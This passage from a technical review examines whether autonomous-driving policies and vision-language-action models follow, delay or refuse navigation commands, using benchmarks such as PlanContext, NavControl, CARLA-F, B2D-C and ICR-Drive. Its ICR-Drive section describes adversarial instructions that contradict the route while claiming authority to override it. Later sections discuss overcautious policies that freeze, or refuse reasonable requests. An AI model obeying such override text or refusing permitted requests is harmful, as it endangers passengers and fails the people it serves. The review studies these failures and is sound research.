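Almost half of the models' plans ended on the branch requested by the new command, so the models responded to it much more often than the 10% success rate suggests. But only about a quarter of those plans were also safe and stayed within the permitted area, so most failures after the choice of branch were in carrying out the turn. Requiring the models to be right under both commands lowered the success rate by only another 1.4 percentage points.

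Some of these turns may be impossible. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 5 metres before the split. To take a bend with a 10-metre radius at a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², it has to slow to about 5.5 metres per second. That requires braking at 7 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. Li, Gao and colleagues don't list a check that the car can slow down in time, and they don't give a score for a human or a rule-based planner, so we don't know how far 22.46% is below the achievable maximum.

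The breakdown by urgency fits this concern. The models succeeded in 3.2% of the most urgent third of the follow cases and 15.6% of the least urgent third, which is still low. The success rate was also 13 percentage points higher when the new road branched off at 90 degrees or more than when it branched off at less than 60 degrees. If physical limits were the main problem, sharp turns should be harder, unless the cars were approaching them more slowly.

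The hold-back score mixes obedience with general driving skill too. When the car had already passed the split, 88% of plans correctly kept to the original route. Only 35% succeeded overall, mostly because the car left the permitted area or failed a safety check. These scenes catch the car in or just after a turn, where some models probably drive badly whatever the command is. (What a policy should do when a command cannot be carried out safely is a separate question.)

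Only 3.5% of plans made the requested lane change, although 98% stayed in the permitted area. Another likely cause of this failure is that the command is ambiguous. NAVSIM assigns "left" or "right" when the route's centre line shifts more than two metres sideways over the next 20 metres, so the same word covers turns, lane changes and sharp curves. Li, Gao and colleagues found that only some recorded lane changes had such a label. A policy trained on those labels has little basis for treating "left" on a straight road as an instruction to change lane. I would treat this result more as evidence of an ambiguous command than as evidence that the policy ignores commands.

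The automatic grading itself seems reliable. Three reviewers checked 11,500 of the individual results without seeing the grades, and they disagreed with about 0.7%.

### What each test can establish

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a recorded path | How well the policy predicts the human driver's next few seconds | Whether it used the cameras or the command |
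| PDM score with true commands | Whether short plans are safe and stay on the road | Whether the command affected them |
| Retraining with false commands | How much the command adds to the benchmark score | Whether a policy trained on true commands obeys them |
| Changing the command for a trained policy | Whether the plan changes, and in the right direction | Whether the car can complete the turn when it drives |
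| Closed-loop driving with true commands | Whether the car reaches its destination | Whether it would go elsewhere if told to |

A high PDM score is still useful because it correlates with good closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues found that ego progress is the best single predictor of the driving score, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. But both benchmarks always give the policy the true route, so a policy can do well on both without using the command if it guesses the likely route from the road and the car's motion, especially on routes as short as Bench2Drive's.

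In PlanContext, the policy produces only a single four-second plan even when the command is changed, so it never has to correct its own errors halfway through the new turn. A full test of whether the policy follows commands has to let it drive from the same starting point under each available command. Wu and colleagues also test several commands in one scene, and they give a response credit only if it is both safe and in the right direction.

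A vision-language-action model can also describe what it is going to do, but a good description is weak evidence of how it will drive. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked such models how the car's behaviour would change if something in the scene were different, and had them plan a path for the changed scene. Models that answered more questions correctly did not tend to plan more accurate paths. Most models either reacted too strongly to the change or planned nearly the same path as before.

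## Why do policies ignore commands, and what makes them follow?

Each moment in a driving log comes with a single command, the one the expert obeyed. If the view from the car already shows which way the expert is about to turn, a network can match the expert's actions without using the command, and the training loss does not penalize this.

### One command per scene

Suppose drivers approaching our T-junction keep near the centre line before turning left and near the kerb before turning right. Two policies train on recordings of these drivers. One learns to turn in the commanded direction, and the other learns to turn towards whichever side of the lane the car is on.

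| Car's position | Command | In the log? | Expert | Policy using the command | Policy using the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre line | left | yes | left | left | left |
| Near the kerb | right | yes | right | right | right |
| Near the centre line | right | no | – | right | left |
| Near the kerb | left | no | – | left | right |

Both policies match the expert in the two logged rows, so both have a loss of zero. They differ only on combinations of view and command that the log does not contain. The training objective compares F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ) with aᵢ, so F's output for the same view and a different command does not affect the loss. Which rule a network learns depends on which is easier to learn.

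Real logs also contain views that give no hint of the turn, and using the command on those frames lowers the average loss, but only slightly. If one frame in twenty is near a junction, and in 5% of those steering at −0.5 and +0.5 are equally likely given the view, using the command lowers the average squared error by 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.0006.

Giving each command its own branch, as the 2017 network does, guarantees that the command has some effect, but it doesn't supply the missing training examples. The "right" branch never trains on a car near the centre line, so its output there is extrapolated from other positions.

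If this explanation is correct, more recordings of the same kind should not make a policy follow commands more often. Xie and colleagues trained a plain vision-language-action model on a fifth of their CARLA data and then on all of it, and the share of instructions it followed fell from 65.3% to 55.1%. This result is consistent with the explanation, but the larger dataset also made the model better at handling unsafe instructions, so it may have followed fewer instructions because it had become more cautious.

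### Adding the missing commands

Wu and colleagues built the NavControl dataset to fill in those rows. In each NAVSIM scene, their software follows the map ahead of the car and looks for a junction that the car can reach within two seconds and leave in at least two directions. An exit counts as left or right if it turns more than 30 degrees away from the current road. The search found 14,918 scenes, with 34,268 scene-command pairs.

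NAVSIM can score any path through a recorded scene, so nobody had to drive the alternative routes. Wu and colleagues took 4,096 candidate paths, clustered from human driving, and rescored them all for each command, using the commanded route in place of the expert's. An imitation learning policy then learns to copy the candidate with the best score for each command.

They also defined two measures:

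- *NAVI*, or navigation compliance, is 1 if the last point of the planned path lies on a lane of the commanded route, and otherwise 0.
- The *Controllability Measure* is the average of NAVI × PDM score over all the commands that the junction permits.

Suppose a policy plans the same left turn at the T-junction for both commands, with a PDM score of 0.9 each time. Its NAVI is 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", so its Controllability Measure is 0.45.

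The table shows results on 1,512 test scenes, in percent, before and after training with the additional commands.

| Policy | NAVI | PDM score | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | 62.8 → 70.2 | 68.8 → 61.8 | 49.9 → 48.6 |
| TransFuser | 67.5 → 81.5 | 83.4 → 72.6 | 59.4 → 62.6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 69.6 → 74.8 | 91.4 → 88.3 | 63.8 → 66.5 |
| NaviHydra | 73.9 → 87.6 | 91.4 → 88.0 | 67.6 → 77.5 |

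Hydra-MDP's score of 69.6 overstates how well it follows commands, because 1,512 of the test's 3,531 commands are the ones the human drivers followed. A policy that always took the human's route, whatever the command, would score about 43. If Hydra-MDP followed all 1,512 of those commands, it followed about 47% of the alternatives. By the same calculation, the additional data raised the share of alternatives followed from about 43% to 68% for TransFuser and from 54% to 78% for NaviHydra.

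### Why the driving got worse

Wu and colleagues attribute the lower PDM scores to the difficulty of junctions, where turning leaves less room for error than driving straight. The test scenes were the same before and after, but the policies attempted the turns more often. A policy that ignores a "right" command and continues straight avoids a difficult manoeuvre, with barely any penalty to its PDM score.

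This can't be the whole explanation for TransFuser. Its Controllability Measure rose by 3.2 points while its NAVI rose by 14. If it still drove as well on the commands it already obeyed, the newly obeyed commands would have an average PDM score of only about 23. More likely, the new training also made it worse at some turns it had been making properly. TransFuser's score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 96.7 to 88.8, and its comfort score fell from 99.8 to 89.9.

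The training targets may be partly responsible. TransFuser copies a path that a human drove in that scene when it trains on the original data, but in the added data it copies the best of 4,096 ready-made paths, which may fit the junction only roughly. The replayed traffic can also make a new turn look more dangerous than it would be, because the other cars don't react to the policy.

NaviHydra, Wu and colleagues' extension of Hydra-MDP, lost much less. Hydra-MDP predicts scores for each candidate path and picks the best. NaviHydra also predicts NAVI and looks up what the scene contains along each candidate. When Wu and colleagues removed the NAVI prediction from training, NAVI on the test fell from 87.6 to 64.8, even though the model apparently still trained on the alternative commands. Alternative commands are of little use to a policy that selects paths by their scores unless one of those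 scores depends on the route.

### Imagined actions

SimLingo addresses the same problem in a simulator. Renz and colleagues point out that if instructions are written to match what the expert did, a model can infer the action from the image without processing the words. Their remedy, *Action Dreaming*, pairs each recorded image with several instructions, each with its own action.

A program computes these actions from the saved positions and speeds of the vehicles in the scene. To produce a lane change, it does the following:

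1. It chooses a frame in which the car is neither in a junction nor already changing lane.
2. It lists the neighbouring lanes, including parking lanes and pavements, and picks one.
3. It bends the expert's path into that lane, starting at a random distance and over a random length that suits the car's speed.
4. The expert program's controllers calculate how to steer and accelerate along the new path.
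5. A *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats the car as one steered front wheel and one fixed rear wheel, calculates where those actions would take the car.
6. The program checks the result for collisions while all other traffic repeats its recorded movements.

Other instructions are to speed up, slow down, reach a given speed or drive towards an object. For a traffic cone, the program changes the path to pass through the cone and calculates the speed needed to reach it. The car never carries out these actions, so the dataset can safely include collisions and driving on the pavement. A label records whether each action would have been safe.

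During training, half the samples came from the expert's driving and half from imagined actions. In half of the imagined samples, a flag required the model to follow any instruction. In the other half, the model had to decide whether to reject the instruction.

Renz and colleagues tested SimLingo open-loop in a town they had kept out of the imagined training data. A model trained only on the simulator's standard commands followed about a quarter of all instructions and 3% of those to change lanes. Training with Action Dreaming raised the overall success rate to 73%. Xie and colleagues report that SimLingo succeeded on 83% of lane changes in that test.

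The rule for a successful lane change was lenient, since the planned path only had to end closer to the imagined endpoint than to the expert's. If the two lanes are 3.5 metres apart, a path that moves 1.8 metres sideways passes, although the car would end up straddling the line.

### Lane changes when the car actually drives

Xie and colleagues built CARLA-F to test whether policies follow instructions in closed-loop driving. Its 210 routes have no other traffic and every traffic light is green, so disobeying an instruction is never justified. Each route begins with an instruction about speed, followed by one or more manoeuvres.

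A turn counts as successful if the car ends up within 15 metres of the right place. For a lane change, the car has to spend most of the last fifth of the section in the correct lane. Once a car fails one manoeuvre, all later ones on that route also count as failed. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Policy | Input | Left turn | Right turn | Straight on | Lane change left | Lane change right |
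|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | command | 100 | 100 | 94 | 61 | 59 |
| MindDrive | command | 100 | 92 | 94 | 33 | 38 |
| AutoMoT | command | 98 | 100 | 98 | 21 | 28 |
| SimLingo | command | 100 | 92 | 85 | 15 | 7 |
| SimLingo | words | 84 | 80 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeDriveVLA | command | 89 | 90 | 80 | 61 | 59 |
| SafeDriveVLA | words | 93 | 90 | 85 | 64 | 72 |

The policies use commands to decide which way to go. The test gives commands where the road has the most options, and some routes start from the same place with different commands. A policy that always preferred the same direction at a given junction could not score above 90% on left turns, right turns and going straight.

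Lane changes are much less reliable. SimLingo failed all of them when it received the instruction in words, a total of 62 if, as the percentages fit, there were 33 to the left and 29 to the right. A setting meant to make SimLingo prioritize instructions did not help. Failures earlier on the routes can't explain most of this, because with plain commands SimLingo made nearly all its turns but only 7 of the 62 lane changes.

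Action Dreaming should have produced the opposite pattern, because according to its appendix it generated alternative lane changes but no alternative turns at junctions. The lenient open-loop rule probably explains part of the gap between 83% and 0%.

Another likely reason is that Action Dreaming creates new actions but no new images. Its lane changes all start from frames in which the expert was not changing lane. Once the car is halfway across the line, its camera shows a view that the imagined lane changes never included. This kind of distribution shift is a general problem in behaviour cloning. The expert's own lane changes do contain such views, but they are paired with the simulator's standard commands, not free-form instructions.

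SafeDriveVLA learned from the same expert program's recordings and did far better. Its network also receives a forecast of what would happen if the car followed the instruction. Without that forecast, it completed only 15% of lane changes to the left and 24% of those to the right.

### Instructions given before the manoeuvre

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer look at when the instruction was created. In many datasets, someone watches a completed drive and writes the instruction by describing what the driver did, whereas a passenger or navigation app gives the instruction before the driver acts.

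Let A be the car's path, S the situation just before the instruction, and L′ a label that an annotator writes after the drive. The notation do(L′ = ℓ′) means that somebody sets the label to ℓ′, instead of finding it there. Changing a label afterwards can't alter a drive that is already over, so

P(A | do(L′ = ℓ′), S) = P(A | S)

But the annotator saw the drive, so the label still predicts it, and in general

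P(A | L′ = ℓ′, S) ≠ P(A | S)

Suppose a log contains 100 drives through our T-junction, of which 30 went left. If a researcher selects the drives labelled "turn left", all of them went left, but relabelling all 100 drives "turn left" would still leave only 30 left turns.

An instruction L spoken before the driver acts can change what the driver does, so P(A | do(L = ℓ), S) may differ from P(A | S). The two may also be the same, because the driver may already know the destination and would have made the same turn without the instruction. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer caution that the order of events makes a causal effect possible but doesn't prove it.

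They also stress that these equations describe the human's drive, not the policy trained on it. Behaviour cloning uses only observations, commands and actions, so the training data would be identical if an annotator had attached the same words to the same frames as the passenger did.

Labels taken from instructions given during the drive can differ in content and timing from labels based on the next few seconds of driving. On 87 manoeuvres that both a passenger and Google Maps announced, the app gave its first instruction a median of 24.7 seconds before the manoeuvre was complete, and the passenger 22.8 seconds. These early instructions cover frames in which the car has not yet slowed down or changed position, where the command carries the most information. Labels based on the next few seconds of driving miss those frames.

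### The test at 117 intersections

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer fine-tuned four models on 54 drives guided by Google Maps and tested them on their recordings from 117 intersections. They paused each recording at 15, 5 and 0 metres from the stop line, gave the model each legal instruction, and also ran it without one. The score counts only instructions that the driver had not followed.

*Accuracy* is the share of plans that go in the requested direction. *Gain* is accuracy minus the score that plans made without an instruction would get on the same requests, which removes cases where the model would have gone that way anyway. The "parked" version repeats the last image and sets the car's past motion to zero.

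Each cell shows accuracy in percent, with the gain in percentage points in brackets.

| Model | 15 m | 5 m | 0 m, driving | 0 m, parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31 (+2) | 27 (+2) | 23 (+1) | 27 (0) |
| Alpamayo 1.5, fine-tuned | 24 (+4) | 13 (+3) | 1 (0) | 19 (0) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 32 (+8) | 10 (+2) | 2 (0) | 15 (−1) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, fine-tuned | 55 (+31) | 25 (+18) | 4 (+3) | 34 (+15) |
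| Qwen-Drive, sentence | 43 (+19) | 34 (+21) | 93 (+86) | 21 (+15) |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence, fine-tuned | 42 (+17) | 35 (+22) | 45 (+42) | 59 (+33) |
| Qwen-Drive, with command | 78 (+54) | 89 (+77) | 93 (+86) | 21 (+15) |
| Impromptu VLA | 29 (0) | 27 (0) | 29 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Impromptu VLA, fine-tuned | 29 (0) | 14 (−1) | 7 (+4) | 0 (0) |

Fine-tuning raised Alpamayo 2 Super's responsiveness to instructions by 31 points at 15 metres and 18 points at 5 metres, but the model still went the wrong way in 45% and 75% of cases, respectively. Its path error on ordinary passenger drives was about the same with and without the instruction, so that measure would not have shown the improvement.

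Results from the other models give little support to the idea that prerecorded instructions teach a model to follow commands. Fine-tuning hardly changed Qwen-Drive's gain at 15 and 5 metres. Alpamayo 1.5 improved by one or two points, and Impromptu VLA, which had not been trained to accept instructions, remained close to zero. The fine-tuning data still contained only one instruction per scene, so these results roughly fit the one-command explanation.

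Martinez-Sanchez and Greer also have not yet trained models on labels written afterwards for comparison, although four people have annotated the same recordings for that purpose. The gains could therefore come from adapting to the camera, the city or the wording.

Qwen-Drive did best with a plain command. At 5 metres it followed 89% of the alternatives with the command and 34% with the sentence alone. SimLingo also did better with commands in CARLA-F, so part of what looks like disobedience is a failure to connect a sentence with a manoeuvre. (At the stop line, the figures for Qwen-Drive with and without the command are identical, which suggests that the researchers ran only one version there.)

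The parked test, which removes the car's recent motion, changed the two models' gains in opposite directions. The gain of the fine-tuned Alpamayo 2 Super rose from 3 to 15 points, as one would expect if the motion had been revealing the original turn. The gain of the original Qwen-Drive fell from 86 to 15 points. Neither result isolates the effect of motion, because a frozen video is unlike anything in normal driving and changes the images as well as the motion data.

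### Why one test gives 90% and another 22%

In CARLA-F, policies completed about 90% or more of commanded turns. In PlanContext, which changes the command in a recorded scene, the best of 23 models succeeded in 22.46% of cases where the new route was immediately available. The two tests used different models, which may explain some of the gap, and they also differ in several other important ways.

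| | CARLA-F | PlanContext |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | The whole approach | Less than 2 seconds to the split |
| Traffic | None, and all lights green | As recorded |
| Car's past motion | Results from its own driving under the command | Results from a human following another command |
| Scenes | Simulated | Recorded on real roads |
| A turn succeeds if | The car ends within 15 m of the right place | The plan takes the right road, keeps the whole car in the permitted area and passes every safety check |

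The success criterion probably explains much of the difference. NavControl also uses NAVSIM scenes with a junction less than two seconds away, but its NAVI measure depends only on where the planned path ends. By the estimate above, TransFuser followed about 43% of the alternative commands in NavControl, compared with 13.8% in PlanContext. Many of the plans that fail in PlanContext may therefore head for the right road but break one of PlanContext's other conditions.

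Time also matters, but even in the least urgent third of PlanContext's cases the success rate was only 15.6%.

Traffic has a smaller effect than the contrast with CARLA-F's empty roads suggests. Li and colleagues found that success was 10 percentage points lower when at least two road users were on the side the car had to move to than when that side was clear. Because success averaged 10% overall, it can hardly have exceeded 20% even when that side was clear. Success was slightly higher when traffic in general was dense.

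The car's past motion may matter more. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on turns in NAVSIM with the original command. Their plans succeeded 86–95% of the time, also under a strict rule. Two of those models, DrivoR and AutoVLA, succeeded 20% and 12% of the time in PlanContext with a changed command. The rules and scenes are not identical, but the models can evidently plan a turn in recorded scenes when the command agrees with what the car is already doing.

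Planning a turn is still easier than driving one. *LaWanle* also contains 269 turns in three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings. When the same four models drove these turns with the correct command, they passed only 9–68%, depending on the model and simulator, while the recorded human drives passed 88–100%. Most failures did not involve other vehicles, and late commands did not explain them.

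Gao and colleagues traced many failures to small errors in the car's heading inside the junction. They tested three policies by rotating the car 4 degrees at the entrance to turns that the policy normally passed. Between a fifth and a third of those turns then failed, depending on the policy. When they corrected the heading of the plans in failed turns, about half succeeded. Corrections of the same size in a random direction rescued almost none.

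Further training can repair such errors, though better commands can't. Gao and colleagues took openpilot's lane-keeping model and trained 5% of its parameters, first on recorded driving and then with DAgger, which labels the situations the policy itself gets into. In the simulator used for training, its success rate on turns rose from 19% to 51% after the first stage and to 76% after the second. The rate also rose in the other two simulators, from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%.

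CARLA-F's high scores therefore show that policies can use a turn command on an empty simulated road when they have plenty of time, but are only weak evidence of how well those policies would turn on a real road.

A stricter closed-loop test starts the car twice from the same position with opposite instructions. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) did this in CARLA with 64 pairs of instructions, each in three wordings. The instructions include turns and harder tasks, such as parking in a named space or keeping to a speed range. SimLingo completed 7.8% of the individual instructions, and it completed both instructions in only 1.0% of the pairs. Under looser criteria, it completed both in 36% of the pairs.

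Across six models, 93.2% of successes had no matching success with the opposite instruction. You et al. treat this as evidence that language has little control over the car. However, the models succeeded so rarely that about 91% of successes would have no match even if success with one instruction were independent of success with the other.

LMDrive completed 47 of 384 individual runs, the most of the six models. At that rate, chance alone should have produced about three complete pairs, but there were none. In 14 cases it carried out an instruction in all three wordings but never carried out the alternative, as a policy with one preferred action in each scene would.

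## What should the car do when a command is unsafe or impossible?

Suppose the car reaches our T-junction with the command "left" active while a cyclist is crossing the street on the left. It should wait for the cyclist to pass and then turn left. If roadworks have closed that street, it should not turn left. And if a passenger says to turn left without stopping, the car should follow the instruction to turn left but ignore the instruction not to stop.

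In a modular stack, the behaviour planner handles unsafe or impossible commands with hand-written rules that check the route instruction against lights, traffic and pedestrians. An end-to-end policy has no such rules, so it has to learn from its training data when to carry out, delay or refuse a command.

### Two decisions in one recorded path

Xie and colleagues argue that behaviour cloning is a poor way to teach a car when to delay or refuse a command, because the expert's path merges the decision whether to comply now with the decision how to move. Suppose the command is to change to the left lane. The expert moves over at once if the lane is clear, waits a few seconds if a car is alongside, and stays put if the manoeuvre is unsafe. The command is the same each time and the three camera images may look much alike, but the recorded paths differ. The loss compares only the paths, so nothing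 in the training signal directly marks two of them as showing a postponed or abandoned command.

The log also lacks many important cases. Its commands come from a planned route, so nearly all of them can eventually be carried out safely. It therefore contains many examples of waiting to carry out a command but very few of refusing one. A passenger who can speak freely to the car can ask for things that no route planner would.

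Developers have tried to supply the missing examples. Wang and colleagues altered the issued commands in their 2019 training data but kept the executed ones sensible. Renz and colleagues included dangerous instructions among SimLingo's imagined actions so the model could learn to reject them.

### Unsafe instructions in a simulator

To test SimLingo's training, Xie and colleagues built B2D-C from 150 Bench2Drive routes, five for each of 30 kinds of situation. The policy receives an instruction in words just as the dangerous event begins, and has no other navigation signal. Some instructions tell the car to stay in its lane and drive towards an obstacle, some to speed up while a pedestrian is crossing, and some to turn without giving way.

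The danger comes only partly from the scene, although the scene is supposed to be its source. Speeding up would be harmless on an open highway, but many of the instructions also tell the car to disregard everything else, which is unsafe on any road.

The usual Bench2Drive scoring applies, so a car that stops permanently does not succeed. SimLingo ran in its default setting, one that prioritizes instructions, and one that asks it to reject unsafe instructions.

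| SimLingo setting | Driving score | Success rate | Collisions | Traffic violations | Left the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 72.8 | 36.7% | 66 | 60 | 18 |
| Instructions first | 56.3 | 12.7% | 166 | 57 | 32 |
| Safety | 72.8 | 38.0% | 60 | 61 | 11 |

When set to put instructions first, SimLingo succeeded on 19 of 150 routes and had more than one collision per route. With the safety setting, it succeeded on only two more routes than with the default. SimLingo's success rate is about 67% on ordinary Bench2Drive, but that test covers 220 routes and supplies target points or plain commands instead of sentences. The unsafe instructions probably explain most, but not necessarily all, of the difference in success rates.

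### Unsafe commands in recorded scenes

Xie and colleagues also chose 300 recorded NAVSIM scenes and replaced the command in each with a "left" or "right" that would be dangerous to follow. Following it would take the car off the drivable area or into the oncoming lane in 174 scenes and cause a collision in the other 126. They tested four vision-language-action models.

| Model | PDM score, original | PDM score, unsafe command | Drivable area compliance, unsafe command |
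|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 88.2 | 70.7 | 79.0 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 87.0 | 76.9 | 87.0 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.5 | 81.7 | 91.3 |
| CuriousVLA | 90.6 | 84.4 | 93.0 |

The PDM scores drop by 6.2 points for CuriousVLA to 17.5 for AutoVLA, but the two columns of scores may not describe the same scenes. Drivable area compliance is either 0 or 1 in each scene, so its average over 300 scenes must be a multiple of a third of a percentage point. The four figures in the last column fit this, but three of the four original figures (94.9, 95.2 and 97.2) do not, so they apparently come from a different set of scenes, perhaps the full test set. If so, part of each drop may reflect harder scenes. Li and colleagues saw such a drop in many models on the PlanContext scenes, even with the original command.

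Comparing the models under unsafe commands avoids this problem. AutoVLA planned to leave the drivable area in 63 of the 300 scenes, and CuriousVLA did so in 21. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models blindly follow the command. That seems too strong, because a model that carried out every command would have produced an unsafe plan in all 300 scenes, far more than AutoVLA's 63.

### Predicting whether to comply

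SafeDriveVLA, the policy that Xie and colleagues propose, makes the decision about compliance a separate output. Before training, software gives each recorded frame one of three *modes*, based on what the expert did in the next 2.5 seconds:

- *Strict* means that the expert carried out the command straight away. In a turn, the car covered at least 70% of the greatest distance it could have driven in that time.
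- *Cautious* means that the expert made partial progress, between 10% and 70% in a turn.
- *Fallback* means that the expert did not carry out the command for now. In a turn, the car covered less than 10% of the distance, for instance because it was standing at the junction.

For lane changes, the rules use how soon the car starts to move sideways. For driving straight, they use speed, braking and sideways movement.

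When the policy drives, it has no access to the future path and must predict the mode. It does so in these steps:

1. Software matches words in the instruction to one of six manoeuvres, such as turning left.
2. It looks up a standard movement for that manoeuvre, which in most cases is an average of 20,000 recorded paths.
3. A *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, works out what the camera would record over the next 2.5 seconds if the car made that movement. It outputs compressed lists of numbers, not pictures.
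4. The policy receives these predictions with the current image and the instruction, and outputs a mode.
5. It then outputs ten short movements of a quarter of a second each, which depend on the chosen mode. A separate output supplies the path for steering.

Training can now penalise a wrong decision about whether to follow a command separately from a badly executed movement. The mode also affects the driving. Xie and colleagues forced the policy into each mode in a scene with a vehicle blocking the road. The policy planned almost no movement in fallback mode but planned to move forward in the other two.

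The labels record what the car did but not why, so they are less precise than their names suggest. In a sample of 3,225 frames, 44% were labelled fallback, including more than 70% of those with a lane-change command. In most lane-change frames, the expert hasn't crossed into the next lane yet, so a car that will change lanes in three seconds can get the same label as one whose driver has judged the manoeuvre too dangerous.

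SafeDriveVLA's predicted mode matched the label in 90.2% of 600 frames not used in training. The rate was lowest for left turns, at 77%, perhaps because small differences in oncoming traffic determine whether the label is "strict" or "cautious". The rates for lane changes, 94% and 97%, are less impressive because always predicting "fallback" for them would probably be right more than 70% of the time.

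### What the mode and the world model each add

Xie and colleagues trained three versions of the same network, one with neither addition, one with only the mode, and one with both. They measured how many instructions each version followed on the empty roads of CARLA-F and how it drove when given the unsafe instructions in B2D-C.

| Version | Instructions followed, empty roads | Success, unsafe instructions | Collisions | Traffic violations |
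|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 55.1% | 45.3% | 46 | 47 |
| With mode | 59.8% | 70.5% | 40 | 10 |
| With mode and world model | 83.0% | 67.3% | 38 | 9 |

The mode accounts for the whole gain in safety, and nearly all of that gain is fewer traffic violations. Collisions fell from 46 to 40, which could be chance. The complete policy still had 38 collisions on 150 routes, or about one for every four routes. Its success rate of 67.3% is close to its 68.6% on ordinary Bench2Drive, so many of the remaining failures may have little to do with the instructions.

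The complete policy's success rate is 29 points higher than that of SimLingo's safety setting, a difference of more than five standard errors. The plain network, without either addition, accounts for about 7 of those points.

The world model raised the policy's instruction-following rate by 23 percentage points but did not make it measurably safer. Xie and colleagues explain that a policy given only the mode is too cautious because it can't predict the result of following an instruction. With the world model's prediction, the policy can identify when an instruction is safe to follow.

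A simpler possibility is that the imagined future, because it depends on the manoeuvre named in the instruction, also repeats the command to the network in a form that is harder to ignore. The imagined lane change supports this explanation. The average of the recorded lane changes barely moved sideways, so the team replaced it with a shift of a full lane width in the first half second. No car can move sideways that fast, so the replacement is a poor forecast, but it gives the network a very distinct signal.

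The world model does contain some information about danger. In clips that began without a hazard, a classifier used the model's predictions to detect later hazards. It ranked a hazardous moment above a safe one 70–74% of the time, compared with 63–68% when it used only the first view. Giving the policy the standard movement directly, without the world model, could separate the two explanations. Xie and colleagues instead imagined the car continuing its recent motion, which lowered performance on all three of their tests. That change removes both the forecast of obeying and the repeated command, so the drop in performance fits either explanation.

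Training on the larger dataset raised the plain network's driving score under unsafe instructions from 70.6 to 79.2 but lowered its command following from 65.3% to 55.1%. The other two versions changed in the same directions. One plausible reason is that the expert's recordings contain so many postponed commands that more of them mainly teach the network to hold back from following commands.

The complete policy may also look safe partly because it follows speed instructions poorly. On empty roads, it missed the requested speed by an average of 4.28 m/s (about 15 km/h), compared with 1.44 m/s for SimLingo in its default setting. The world model predicts the same movement whatever speed the passenger requests, and the 83% average excludes speed instructions. Many of the unsafe instructions in B2D-C ask for a dangerous speed, and a car that can't reach that speed will avoid some of the dangers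 without recognising them. Separate results for speed and turning instructions would show how large this effect is.

In a smaller test, Xie and colleagues used 15 routes with instructions that would be unsafe in any scene, such as deliberately hitting something. These instructions lowered SimLingo's driving score from 95.7 to 76.0, the plain network's from 93.0 to 69.7, and SafeDriveVLA's from 94.7 to 83.9. Each model drove the same routes with and without the instructions, so route difficulty can't explain the drops, but 15 routes are too few to measure the drops precisely.

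### Reworded and contradictory instructions

An instruction can also cause trouble when the scene is safe. Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026), in *ICR-Drive*, kept the CARLA route, weather, traffic and random seed fixed and changed only the wording. They tested two policies that take directions in words, LMDrive and BEVDriver, on a set of short routes and a set of longer ones. For each route they generated 32 variants, eight of each of four kinds: paraphrases, versions with details such as the turn direction removed, versions with typing errors, and instructions that contradict the route while claiming the authority to override it. These are the driving scores:

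| Instruction | LMDrive, short | BEVDriver, short | LMDrive, long | BEVDriver, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Paraphrase | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Details removed | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Typing errors | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Contradiction | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

On short routes, contradictory instructions roughly halved both scores, and harmless paraphrases lowered LMDrive's score by 15 points. On long routes, typing errors raised LMDrive's score by 9.4 points. Spelling mistakes should not improve driving, so this increase suggests that differences of 5 or 10 points may not mean much. When Hamid and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write the variants instead, typing errors lowered the same score by 5.0 points, and contradictions lowered BEVDriver's score on short routes by 12.8 points rather than 32.5. The exact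 wording evidently matters a great deal, which supports their main claim but makes any single figure unreliable.

Part of the drop for instructions with details removed comes from ambiguity in the instructions themselves. For example, "make a turn" at our T-junction doesn't specify left or right. Hamid and colleagues count such instructions as having the same goal as the original, but a human driver would have to ask which direction was meant.

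The contradictory instructions raise a different problem, because Hamid and colleagues score the car against the original route. If a passenger has changed their mind and the new turn is safe, the car should obey. Tests such as PlanContext reward a policy for taking the new route when it is within reach, but Hamid and colleagues' test penalises it. The right response depends on who is speaking and whether that person may change the route, and neither kind of test gives the policy this information.

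### Measuring obedience and refusal together

A policy can look controllable on harmless instructions by obeying everything, or safe on dangerous ones by ignoring everything, so the two results need to be considered together. The square-root formula that combines PlanContext's follow and hold-back scores can also be applied to Xie and colleagues' results, combining the share of instructions followed on empty roads with the success rate under unsafe instructions. SimLingo scores 27 in its instruction-first setting and 46 in its safety setting, and SafeDriveVLA scores 75.

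On empty roads, where obeying was safe, SimLingo followed 55.6% of instructions in both settings. Where obeying was unsafe, the setting that put instructions first successfully completed 38 fewer routes than the other.

A low infraction count can hide a failure to drive. On the long routes of *ICR-Drive*, when the instructions lacked details, BEVDriver's infraction score (where 1 means no infractions) rose from 0.82 to 0.95, but the share of the route it completed fell from 60% to 32%. The car committed fewer infractions because it left the route early or got stuck. Too much caution can also be dangerous. *Vision and Language* (2026) warns that a planner that gives too much weight to words like "stop" or "wait" may freeze when other drivers expect it to proceed.

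Refusing is also only part of a good response. You et al. gave seven systems six requests that conflicted with safety, such as parking in an occupied bay or following another car too closely. The car was supposed to refuse in two cases, fall back on something safe in two, and carry out a safe alternative in the other two. The systems performed the forbidden act in only 3 of the 42 runs, but only 5 runs fully succeeded, all of them refusals. The test had no matching harmless requests, so we can't tell whether the systems that refused would also have refused something reasonable.

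Robot arms have a similar problem with impossible instructions. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) compares runs where the task is possible with runs where something it requires is missing or contradictory. The arms often begin with much the same movements in both.

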